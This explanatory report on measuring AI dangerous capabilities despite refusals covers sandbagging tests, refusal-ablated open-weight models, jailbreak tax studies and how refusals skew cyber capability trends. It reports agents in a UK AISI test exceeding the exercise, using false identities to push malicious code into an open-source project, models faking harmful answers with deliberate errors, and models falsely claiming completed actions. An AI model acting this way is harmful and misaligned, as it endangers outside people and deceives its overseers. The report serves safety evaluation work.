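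To test for sandbagging, the evaluator can give the released and helpful-only models easy problems, with and without information suggesting that a high score will have bad consequences. Suppose the released model gets 97% right without the information and 96% with it, while the helpful-only model falls from 97% to 75%. Since the helpful-only model can do the problems, the 22-point drop must come from holding back. The evaluator would then have to make sure that nothing in the test of dangerous capabilities gives the model a similar reason to do badly. Passing the easy-problem test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model might do its best at arithmetic and still hold back on questions about weapons.

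### The cost of testing without filters

Filters that spoil a measurement can also stop an agent from doing damage during a test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in July 2026 in which the institute ran seven models on two simulated computer networks, with internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions.

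| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the attempts failed because of human vigilance rather than a dependable technical barrier.

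Most of the actions were part of a single line of activity by one agent, which left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. One agent's behavior could therefore raise the count for later runs, so the table does not show that Mythos 5 is seven times as likely as Sol to behave this way.

The results also do not show that switching off the filters caused the behavior, because there were no matching runs with the filters on. UK AISI points to several other causes. The agents were persistent, the task was hard, and nobody had told them to leave outside people and systems alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the exercise, but agents in other runs misbehaved even when they had what they needed. It is also unclear when the agents understood that their actions were real.

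Incidents like this can also invalidate the capability score. If agents can pass material to one another, their runs are not independent, and the success rate is less certain than the number of runs implies. An agent that spends its effort on outside targets may fail a task it could have solved. When the instructions wrongly suggest that a task is impossible, failure reflects the setup more than the model's capability.

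UK AISI staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system on July 28, and within an hour they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models and spent days reviewing every run. The institute now plans to require a justification each time a cyber test uses internet access, to monitor agents while they work, and to check that each task can be solved by the intended route.

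An evaluator can take most of these precautions without making the model less willing to attempt the task. For example, putting a copy of the necessary tools inside the test network removes the main reason for internet access. The instructions can also state which systems are in scope and forbid contact with anyone outside. Some real attackers would have internet access and no such limits, so a score from a closed network may understate what the model could do for them. The evaluator should therefore report the restriction with the score.

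## Testing open-weight models with their refusals removed

Outside evaluators rarely get a helpful-only version of a closed model, but they can make something close to one from an open-weight model. Anyone else who downloads the model can do the same, so a low score caused by refusals is weak evidence about the risk of releasing the weights. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published. The same article, in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel, describes a pilot study that found almost no guardrails on altered open-weight models. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release has to include versions that a malicious party could feasibly make.

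Evaluators can remove a model's refusals by suppressing the internal signal behind them or by training the model further until it complies. If the altered model still refuses some questions or has lost some ability, its score will understate what the original could do. The score may overstate the original's ability if the further training included hazardous material.

Suppose the original model would get 70% of a test on hazardous topics right if it attempted every question. An altered version that has lost 5 points of accuracy and still refuses a random 10% of the questions scores 0.9 × 65% = 58.5%. Another version that also refuses 10% but has gained 8 points from its training scores 0.9 × 78% = 70.2%. This is close to the original model's 70% only because the gain from training roughly offsets the refusals.

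### How the safety gap changes with model size

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, removed the refusals from Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* gives three measures for each model before and after the change:

- Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions on which the model gives the correct letter the highest probability, so refusing can't lower it.
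- Compliance is the share of 1,111 open-ended requests about biological, chemical and cyber attacks that the model answers, as judged by StrongREJECT.
- Generation quality is another language model's rating of the answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

The table shows the biology results for Llama-3. Effective capability is accuracy multiplied by compliance, calculated here from the published scores. "Trained" means fine-tuned on a small set of harmful requests with compliant answers.

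| Model size | Effective capability: original | Ablated | Trained | Quality: original | Ablated | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 3B | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 8B | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 70B (Llama-3.3) | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 405B | 0.03 | none | 0.68 | 0.97 | none | 0.92 |

The safety gap, here the trained version's score minus the original's, grows from 0.32 at 1 billion parameters to 0.65 at 405 billion. It doesn't grow with every increase in model size, because the original 70B model already complied with 18% of the requests, which narrows its gap.

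Greater knowledge explains only part of the growth. Between the ablated 1B and 8B models, accuracy rose from 56% to 74%, but compliance rose from 67% to 98%, so the gap widened largely because removing refusals worked better on the larger model. Between 8B and 70B, compliance hardly changed, and higher accuracy produced the further rise in effective capability.

The quality ratings show damage that does not appear in the accuracy scores. The trained 8B model kept its WMDP accuracy of 73%, but its quality rating fell by 23 points. Ablation changed the Llama models' quality ratings by at most 2 points.

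Attempts to remove refusals can also fail. The researchers found no way to ablate refusals in the smallest Qwen model without disturbing its answers to harmless requests. Training that model on harmful examples lowered its compliance on biology from 74% to 51% and its accuracy from 51% to 45%. By contrast, fine-tuning the 8B Llama model on harmless conversations raised its compliance on biology from 0% to 86%. Someone adapting a model to their own work could therefore remove most of its refusals by accident.

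### Similar compliance with different losses of ability

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, compared three ways of removing refusals from the same two models: ablating refusals, training the models to imitate harmful answers, and using reinforcement learning to reward compliance. All the altered versions scored near the top of a five-point scale of harmful compliance, but they did not keep the same abilities.

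| Model | Version | Following instructions (IFEval) | Programming (HumanEval) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Accepts invented things as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 68.9% | 85.4% | 83.8% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ablated | 69.5% | 84.8% | 84.7% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rewarded | 66.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Imitation-trained | 24.9% | 71.3% | 74.6% | 96.8% |
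| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 60.3% | 68.3% | 76.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ablated | 60.9% | 66.5% | 77.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewarded | 60.9% | 68.9% | 77.5% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation-trained | 23.6% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 98.3% |

An evaluator who used the imitation-trained Llama model would badly underestimate the original model's ability. Ablation lowered scores by at most 1.8 points on the eleven tests of general ability. Rewarding compliance also had a mild effect on most tests, but it lowered Llama's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 71.7% to 65.4%.

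The last column shows how often a model accepts the premise of a question about something that doesn't exist. The rewarded models did so almost every time, and they also claimed to have completed actions they had no means of performing. This is another reason to check an agent's work instead of trusting its report of success.

Two models that comply at similar rates on one set of requests may differ on another. On a second set, the ablated Llama model complied with 77.6% of requests and the imitation-trained one with 46.0%. Kabir and Tiganj also checked whether the compliant answers were valid. The ablated model gave a valid harmful answer to 60.0% of all the requests, and the imitation-trained model to 30.9%.

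The study covers two small models, with one training run for each version. The imitation training was also hard to match to the other methods, because stopping early left compliance lower and continuing did more damage. FAR.AI trained the same Llama model on harmful examples without lowering its WMDP accuracy, so the loss probably depends on how people carry out the training as well as on its type.

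Other evidence on ablation is mixed. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 MMLU questions, which they answered with a single letter. Ablation changed five of the scores by less than a point and lowered the sixth by 2.1 points. But *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that ablated reasoning models generally did worse on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and other hard reasoning problems.

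The difference may arise because a small disturbance has more chances to cause a mistake in a long chain of reasoning. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) makes this argument about school mathematics. But Kabir and Tiganj's ablated models did no worse on it, so the damage may appear only on harder problems or in some models.

### Refusals that survive removal

A model labelled refusal-ablated may still refuse most hazardous requests. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) applied several removal methods to ten open-weight models and tested the results on 972 harmful requests. Gemma-4-31B had both the lowest and the highest refusal rates. It refused 0.6% of the requests after one method and 90.1% after another, slightly more than the original's 89.3%. An evaluator who trusted the refusal-ablated label on the second version would have run much the same test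 as on the released model.

Removing more refusals can also reduce capability more. A stronger variant of a third method lowered Gemma-4-31B's remaining refusals by a further 19.9 points but also lowered its average capability by 21.4 points. Such a model is a worse measure of what the original can do, even though it might look like a better stand-in because it refuses less.

Newer models were not always harder to alter than their predecessors, and some of the differences between them may be due to chance. Young estimates that the refusal rate varies with a standard deviation of about 9 points when the same method is repeated on the same model. The estimate comes from the two smallest models and may not hold for the larger ones.

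An evaluator's failure to remove refusals is weak evidence that others would fail too. Of eight altered models that other people had published, four refused less than Young's best version of the same model. For Qwen3.8-27B, the public version's refusal rate was 1.4%, compared with 14.0% for Young's. The average capability of these four public versions was within a point of the original's.

The remaining refusals may be concentrated in one subject. With one family of refusal-removal methods, the newer Gemma model kept 49 points more refusals than its predecessor on requests for malicious code, but 7 points fewer on the other harmful requests.

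Altering a model to remove its refusals can also make the remaining refusals harder to count. On the altered models' replies, a phrase list and a trained classifier gave refusal rates that differed by an average of 7 percentage points per model, and each method gave the higher rate for some models. The two methods agreed much better on the original models' replies.

### Training that adds ability

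Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They made one version by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, and this version refused almost nothing and kept its score on GPQA. For another version, they also trained the model on biology tasks with a web browser.

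The difference matters on a free-response test about creating biological threats, where the released model scored 0 because it refused and the version trained on biology scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute the model's gains in biology partly to the end of its refusals and partly to greater ability. Someone who compared only these two versions would mistake the whole gain for capability that refusals had hidden. The version trained only to comply helps separate the two causes. Its gain over the released model comes from removing refusals, and any further gain in the biology-trained version comes from the biology training and the browser.

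The original model never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals could not reveal any hidden capability. Further training on hacking challenges raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, but within the margin of error.

The version trained only to comply is the better measure of the knowledge already in the released model. Before the release, OpenAI wanted to know what a skilled attacker with a large computing budget could turn the model into, and the biology-trained version is the better test of that. OpenAI concluded that even the versions trained on biology and cybersecurity did not reach the High capability level in its Preparedness Framework.

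Training on a hazardous subject can also make benchmark scores unreliable. The biology training data included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so a WMDP score for the biology-trained model would partly reflect memorization. The researchers left out the cyber-trained model's scores on high school and college hacking challenges because its training data included those challenges.

### Why a base model is not a clean reference

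Comparing the altered model with its base model may not avoid these problems, because base models can refuse too. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three small base models and to chat models made from them. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

Chatbot conversations in the training data may explain some of these refusals, but probably not those of LLaMA 1 7B, which refused about half of the harmful requests even though its web data predates ChatGPT's release. Its refusals were shorter and blunter than those of the chat model made from it. When the researchers strengthened the base model's refusal signal, it often replied that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. On a capability test, an evaluator could easily mistake such a reply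 for a real lack of ability.

A base model's refusal rate also depends heavily on the prompt. A comment under the post reports that another base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13% of harmful requests with a simple prompt and all of them when the prompt described a helpful assistant. For this reason, Kissane and colleagues warn against relying on the exact rates. The models are old, and current base models may refuse at quite different rates.

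An altered model can score higher than its base model even if the alteration added no knowledge, because the base model may have refused or failed to follow the instructions. A high score from the base model is more informative because it shows that the model had the knowledge before chat training.

### An acceptance test for an altered model

An evaluator should check that an altered model meets three conditions before treating its score as an estimate of the original model's capability. The first two also apply to helpful-only models.

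**The modified model should score the same as the original on harmless tests.** These tests should need the same skills as the hazardous test and be about as hard. School mathematics is a quick early check, but a reasoning model should also keep its score on much harder problems.

A model with its refusals removed should refuse almost none of the hazardous test. The evaluator should count refusals and partial compliance separately for each subject. A high compliance rate is not enough by itself. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model became more compliant overall during fine-tuning while its answers became less harmful.

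Refusals can be removed by ablation or by further training. These methods tend to damage different things, so if the two versions of a model get similar scores, it is less likely that damage to either one determined the result. Neither method should use training material on the hazardous subject, because added knowledge would make the comparison useless.

Suppose an ablated model gets 62% on a test of hazardous capabilities and a model trained to comply gets 54%. On matched harmless questions, the original model gets 80%, the ablated model 79% and the trained model 71%. The trained model scores 8 points below the ablated one on both sets of questions, so damage from the training probably explains the gap. The evaluator should reject the trained model and make another with a less damaging training method before relying on the 62%.

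Now suppose the trained model gets 80% on the harmless questions and 70% on the hazardous test. Damage to the ablated model can't explain its lower score on the hazardous test. The ablated model may still be leaving things out, or the training may have taught the trained model something that helps on the test. The evaluator can look for missing steps in the ablated model's wrong answers and check the training data for material that resembles the test.

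The two versions' answers should also match on individual questions, since both versions could score 60% while getting different questions right. Some differences are normal because a model's answers vary from run to run. The evaluator can run each version several times and check whether answers differ more often between the two versions than between runs of the same version.

An altered model that fails the acceptance test can still provide useful evidence. If the alteration didn't include training on the hazardous subject and the model scores far above chance, the original very probably had that knowledge too. A low score would show very little, because a remaining refusal or damage from the alteration could have caused it.

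## Using jailbreak prompts to measure capability

Outside evaluators can't alter the weights of a closed model. If the developer won't supply a helpful-only version and a truthful statement of authorization hasn't stopped the refusals, evaluators may resort to a jailbreak. A jailbreak often gets answers, but they may be worse than those the model would give if it answered without one.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators can often only send prompts and read the replies. Evaluators who get no access before release have to test the commercial product with its safeguards on, and rate limits may prevent them from running enough questions. Developers have some reason to be cautious about granting more access, since a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version of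 a model to assist a cyberattack.

Outside evaluators also have little time. They had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. An evaluator with a week to find a jailbreak will probably use the first one that works, even though another might degrade the answers less.

### Why the score is a lower bound

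If a jailbroken model scores 60% on a test of hazardous capabilities, it is capable of scoring at least about 60%. It may be able to do better, because the jailbreak may have left some refusals in place or made the answers worse, and another prompt might have worked better. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that AI evaluations in general can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds.

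*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studies models trained to show a capability only when the prompt contains a password. Without the password, it is very hard to find a prompt that reveals the capability, but fine-tuning on a small number of good examples was often enough to recover it. These models were artificial, and failures that arise naturally may look different. Still, the experiment shows that failing to find a working prompt, even after a long search, is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

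A jailbroken score is a valid lower bound only if the evaluator can tell right answers from wrong ones. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) gave more than 80 models harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying and pretending to comply. Many pretended, writing answers that sounded harmful but contained deliberate errors. In one example, a model explained how to make two chemicals that don't exist. In a separate experiment, the researchers instructed models to write such fakes, which fooled the automated judges, including StrongREJECT's. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes.

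Deliberate errors lower the score on a test with known answers, so the score is still a lower bound on the model's capability. If a judge grades the answers by how plausible they look, the same errors can earn credit for knowledge the model hasn't shown. It is unclear how often models make such errors under an ordinary jailbreak, because the experiment offered pretending as an option, and some models, including GPT-5, almost never chose it.

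Counting only the best of several attempts can inflate the score, as can retrying after a refusal. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) tested agents on harmful tasks such as fraud and harassment, using simulated tools. Under a jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 averaged 67.4% per attempt but 90.8% when only the best of five attempts counted. The higher figure applies to an attacker who can try five times and recognise the best result.

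### Defining the jailbreak tax

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that is lost when it answers under a jailbreak:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy.

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the model has lost 20 points out of 80, a tax of 25%.

The measured jailbreak tax depends on how the evaluator counts refusals. Suppose a model that normally gets 80% of questions right still refuses 10% of them under a jailbreak and gets 70% of the rest right. If the evaluator excludes refusals, accuracy is 70%, a tax of 12.5% relative to the original 80%. If the evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers, accuracy is 63% and the tax is about 21%. The lower figure measures only the damage to the answers, while the higher one also includes the refusals that the jailbreak failed to remove.

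The same loss of ability produces a smaller jailbreak tax on a multiple-choice test than on one with open answers, because a model can still get some answers right by guessing. On a four-option test, guessing scores about 25%, so a model that normally scores 80% can't show a tax much above 69% even if the jailbreak destroys its ability completely. If its score falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%, but its margin above chance falls from 55 points to 35, a loss of 36%.

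### Losses from almost nothing to 92%

To calculate the jailbreak tax, an evaluator needs the model's normal accuracy, but refusals prevent the evaluator from measuring this on a hazardous test. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse questions they would normally answer. They used a system prompt or fine-tuning to make Llama 3.1 models refuse mathematics or WMDP's biology questions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to involve crimes or weapons without changing the calculations, so that the model's own safety training made it refuse. In each case, they knew the right answers and could measure the models' accuracy without refusals.

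They then tried eight attacks across five benchmarks. The largest loss was 92% of a model's accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of the school mathematics problems right, and one attack lost it 91% of that accuracy, which would leave it with about 8%. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, which shows that the training or instructions to refuse had not themselves damaged the model's abilities.

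How often an attack got the model to answer was a poor guide to the quality of the answers. Two attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy in that experiment fell by up to 26%. Some of this fall could be chance, because the researchers kept only problems whose harmless version the model had already solved, and a model may miss a problem on the second try. An evaluator who picks the jailbreak with the fewest refusals could therefore choose one that makes the answers much less accurate.

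For most attacks, the jailbreak tax was similarly high on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Harder problems did not consistently raise it either. Under one attack, the 70B model lost more than 80% of its accuracy on the hardest competition mathematics, but an even larger share on school mathematics.

### Smaller losses in stronger Claude models

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about capability in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and ran Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort as well. Their five benchmarks use multiple-choice science questions as stand-ins for hazardous ones. The table shows normal accuracy, mean accuracy under the 28 jailbreaks, and the tax calculated from the two.

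| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5: normal | Jailbroken | Tax | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking: normal | Jailbroken | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2.3% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| VCT, text questions only | 47.9% | 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6.3% |
| CloningScenarios (copying DNA) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 24.5% |
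| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 5.5% |

The mean tax was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6. Most of the Opus figure comes from CloningScenarios, and without that test the Opus mean would be about 3.5%. The published normal scores on CloningScenarios are all multiples of 1/33, so the test probably has only 33 questions, and a few answers can change the result a lot.

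Opus 4.6's results on this test also show how the tax can mislead. At its ordinary thinking effort, the model scored 75.8% normally and 62.7% under jailbreaks, a tax of 17%. With maximum thinking, its jailbroken score rose by more than 10 points, but its normal score rose by 21, so the tax went up to 24.5%. For assessing misuse risk, the jailbroken score matters more than the tax, and its rise is a reason for greater concern.

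The tax tended to be larger on questions that need more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where letting a model reason before it answers adds about 25 points, and 12.0% on WMDP, where reasoning first adds about one point. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive, since they had only five benchmarks and those differ in other ways too.

Models also tended to lose more accuracy when a jailbreak added more text to the question. But the attack that worked best against Anthropic's deployed filters lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2% at maximum thinking. The 7.7% loss is what to expect from a jailbreak picked at random from the 28, and an evaluator who first compares several on harmless questions could probably find one that lowers accuracy less.

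Jailbreaks reduced performance much more in a preliminary test of agents. The researchers applied nine jailbreaks to a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 on 30 open-ended biology research tasks, where it normally scored 58.6%. The jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the question-and-answer tests. The loss from individual jailbreaks ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%. However, the agents followed the instructions in the most complex prompts only part of the time, and a more skilled attacker might adapt the prompts to reduce the loss.

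Andriushchenko and colleagues found that a single simple jailbreak prompt caused little or no loss in performance. On the tasks it didn't refuse, a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, compared with 82% on harmless versions of the same tasks. The equivalent scores for GPT-4o were 84.2% and 89.9%, a drop of about 6%. The comparison shows that agents can work under a jailbreak without losing much capability, but the tasks were fairly easy, so it doesn't show how much a simple prompt would reduce performance on long research tasks.

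### Why the two studies disagree about model size

The models in the two studies hardly overlap in ability. The most capable Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, normally got 82.8% of WMDP's biology questions right. Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Claude models, got 82.2%. The question sets and prompts differed, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Both findings could be true if the tax starts to fall only once models are more capable than these two. Model families may also respond differently to the same prompt.

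The choice of attacks probably also matters. Most of Zhu and colleagues' 28 prompts gave the model extra work before it could reach the question. A stronger model can do this work more reliably, and in a review of transcripts from three models, success at it was closely associated with success on the question. Nikolić and colleagues used some attacks that reworked the prompt in ways that could change or obscure the question. They tried to prevent this, but if any information was lost, a more capable model couldn't recover it.

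Zhu and colleagues also tried ten prompt strategies with every jailbreak, such as asking for an immediate answer or for step-by-step reasoning first, and reported only the best result. No strategy was best more than about a fifth of the time. Haiku 4.5 most often did best answering immediately, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking most often did best working in two stages. Stronger models could therefore make better use of the choice of strategies, which may have lowered their jailbreak tax. Five strategies also gave the answer options in a separate message without the jailbreak, so a model that had failed to understand the question could still make an informed guess.

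How the studies counted refusals doesn't explain the low tax for Opus 4.6. Nikolić and colleagues left refusals out, while Zhu and colleagues divided correct answers by all the questions, which can only raise the tax. Zhu and colleagues' method could explain part of the difference between Haiku and Opus, though, if Haiku more often gave no answer.

The Claude study's four authors all work at Anthropic and were testing the company's models. Their main conclusion is unflattering to Anthropic, because it means that even complex jailbreaks remain dangerous. They recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks reducing a model's ability when they argue that it is safe. But outsiders can't fully repeat the study, because the authors withheld the full jailbreak texts to prevent misuse and many of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty program. Nobody has shown that the trend holds for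 other companies' models, and both Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 now have successors.

### When to use a jailbroken score

A jailbroken model's score is most useful when it is high. If an evaluator wants to know whether a model can pass a threshold, and it passes under a jailbreak, it doesn't matter how much the jailbreak lowered the score. Evaluators should never conclude from a low score alone that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

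For scores in between, the evaluator can estimate the tax with a harmless control set. AgentHarm shows how to build one. Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, so that an agent told to order a fake passport in one version has to report a lost passport in the other. The evaluator runs the control set with and without the jailbreak, calculates the tax, and applies it to the hazardous test:

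estimated capability = jailbroken accuracy / (1 − jailbreak tax).

Suppose a jailbroken model gets 54% of the hazardous questions it answers right. On 200 harmless control questions, it gets 160 right normally and 144 under the jailbreak, a relative drop (the "jailbreak tax") of 10%. Correcting for this drop gives an estimated accuracy of 0.54/0.9 = 60% on the hazardous questions. If the model got 26 control questions right only without the jailbreak and 10 right only with it, the 95% confidence interval for the tax runs from about 3% to 17%, which puts the estimate between about 56% and 65%. That range leaves out the sampling error in the 54% and the questions the model still refused.

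The 54% is a lower bound, but the 60% is an estimate that could be too high or too low. The model passes a 50% threshold without any correction, as long as the test is large enough to rule out luck, but the evaluator can't tell whether it passes a 58% threshold.

The control questions must require about as much reasoning as the hazardous ones, or the corrected score can be too low or too high. Claude Sonnet 4.5's mean jailbroken score on GPQA Diamond was 56.6%, compared with a normal score of 74.2%. Correcting the jailbroken score with the model's 10% tax on WMDP gives an estimate of 63%, which is far too low. Using its 27% tax on CloningScenarios, which needs more reasoning than WMDP, gives 78%, which is closer but too high.

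Even well-matched controls can't show whether the model holds back more when the content is dangerous. Zhu and colleagues had to assume that performance losses on harmless questions carry over to hazardous ones. An evaluator can partly check this assumption by taking the hazardous questions the model answers without a jailbreak and asking them again with one. AgentHarm allowed such a check on Mistral Large 2, which refused only 1.1% of the harmful tasks without a jailbreak. The model scored 82.2% on the harmful tasks without the jailbreak and 80.5% with it, so the prompt itself lowered performance only slightly.

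The evaluator should choose the jailbreak and the prompt strategy on separate practice questions and then keep both fixed. If ten strategies are equally good and each score varies by about 3 points from run to run, the highest of the ten scores will be 4 to 5 points too high on average. The simplest prompt that gets answers is usually the best choice, because a large jailbreak tax (the share of accuracy lost to the jailbreak) magnifies other errors. With a tax of 50%, the evaluator has to double the jailbroken score to correct it, which also doubles any error in that score.

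## Comparing models that refuse different things

Leaderboards and trend lines compare many models at once. If those models refuse different shares of a test, their ranking can depend more on refusal policy than on capability.

Suppose model A can do 80% of the tasks in a test and model B can do 62%. A refuses 30% of the tasks and B refuses 2%, and the refused tasks are about as hard as the rest. If refusals count as failures, A scores 56% and B scores 61%, so the weaker model ranks first.

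A's developer then releases a successor that is equally capable but refuses only 5% of the tasks. It scores 76%, so a chart of the two versions would show a 20-point gain that comes entirely from fewer refusals.

| Model | Capability | Refusal rate | Zero-scored accuracy | Capability an evaluator could infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 56% | 56–86% |
| A's successor | 80% | 5% | 76% | 76–81% |
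| B | 62% | 2% | 61% | 61–63% |

A scores lower than B if it refuses more than about 24% of the tasks. The last column gives the lower and upper bounds for each model, and the ranges for A and B overlap. But A would exceed even B's upper bound if it could do just 23% of the tasks it refused, and on a four-option test, random guessing would get about 25% of them right.

Changes in refusal rates distort the trend in scores. If model A and its successor had both refused 30%, both would have scored 56% and the trend line would correctly have been flat. An increase in refusals from one version to the next can hide real progress.

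### Refusals in UK AISI's cyber trend

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February, the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from the 8 months it had estimated the previous November. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then outperformed both trends.

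An 80% threshold is sensitive to refusals. A model that refuses 10% of tasks has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it may manage only on shorter tasks. A model that refuses more than 20% can't reach the threshold at any task length.

UK AISI does not state in the post whether safeguards were on. They were probably at least partly off, because UK AISI said after its July incident that disabling developers' cyber classifiers had been standard in its cyber testing. But the setup may have varied between models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that the institute tested some models with safeguards that differed from those on the public versions. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists three kinds of access for outside testers of GPT-5, who included UK AISI: the normal filtered service, the model with filters off, and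 a helpful-only or base model.

Refusals could bias the trend in either direction, but they can't have lowered the two newest models' results on the longest tasks. Mythos Preview completed all six of these tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once the institute removed a limit on how much text it could process. If refusals affected the trend, they mainly lowered the scores of earlier models, which would make the recent jump look larger than it was.

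The bias is probably small. The doubling time before Mythos Preview stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out, so refusals by a single model can't explain the trend. UK AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from tests by METR, a research non-profit. Those tests cover software tasks, which models have less reason to refuse.

### How far open-weight models lag

Refusals are a bigger problem for comparisons between open-weight and closed models, because closed models often refuse more. On Cybench, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol refused most attempts and DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none.

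In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. On 70 self-contained cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

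Safeguards hardly affected the open-weight models. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering, and the institute overcame these refusals by retrying the task a few times. The institute does not state which safeguards were active on the closed models or whether it retried the tasks they refused.

If the closed models refused more often than the open-weight models, the estimated gap between them is too small. Suppose the best closed models could do 60% of a test in December and improved by 4 points a month. An open-weight model that refuses nothing and scores 60% in June is six months behind. But if the closed models all refuse 10% of the tasks, they score 54% in December, 57.6% in January and 61.2% in February. The open-weight model then matches a closed model from late January, and the gap appears to be a little over four months.

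The real bias may be smaller than this. The closed models' filters were probably off, and GLM-5.2 matched models from two developers at all four difficulty levels. It would be a coincidence if refusals had lowered both models' scores by the same amount. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. That would make the estimated gap too large and partly offset any bias from refusals.

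The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability and to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in overall capability. These results imply gaps of about four months in cyber capability and six months overall. For its capability tests, CAISI switched off the filters on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but left all models' trained refusals in place. The assessment does not list the setup for Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, the two models that determine the size of the gaps.

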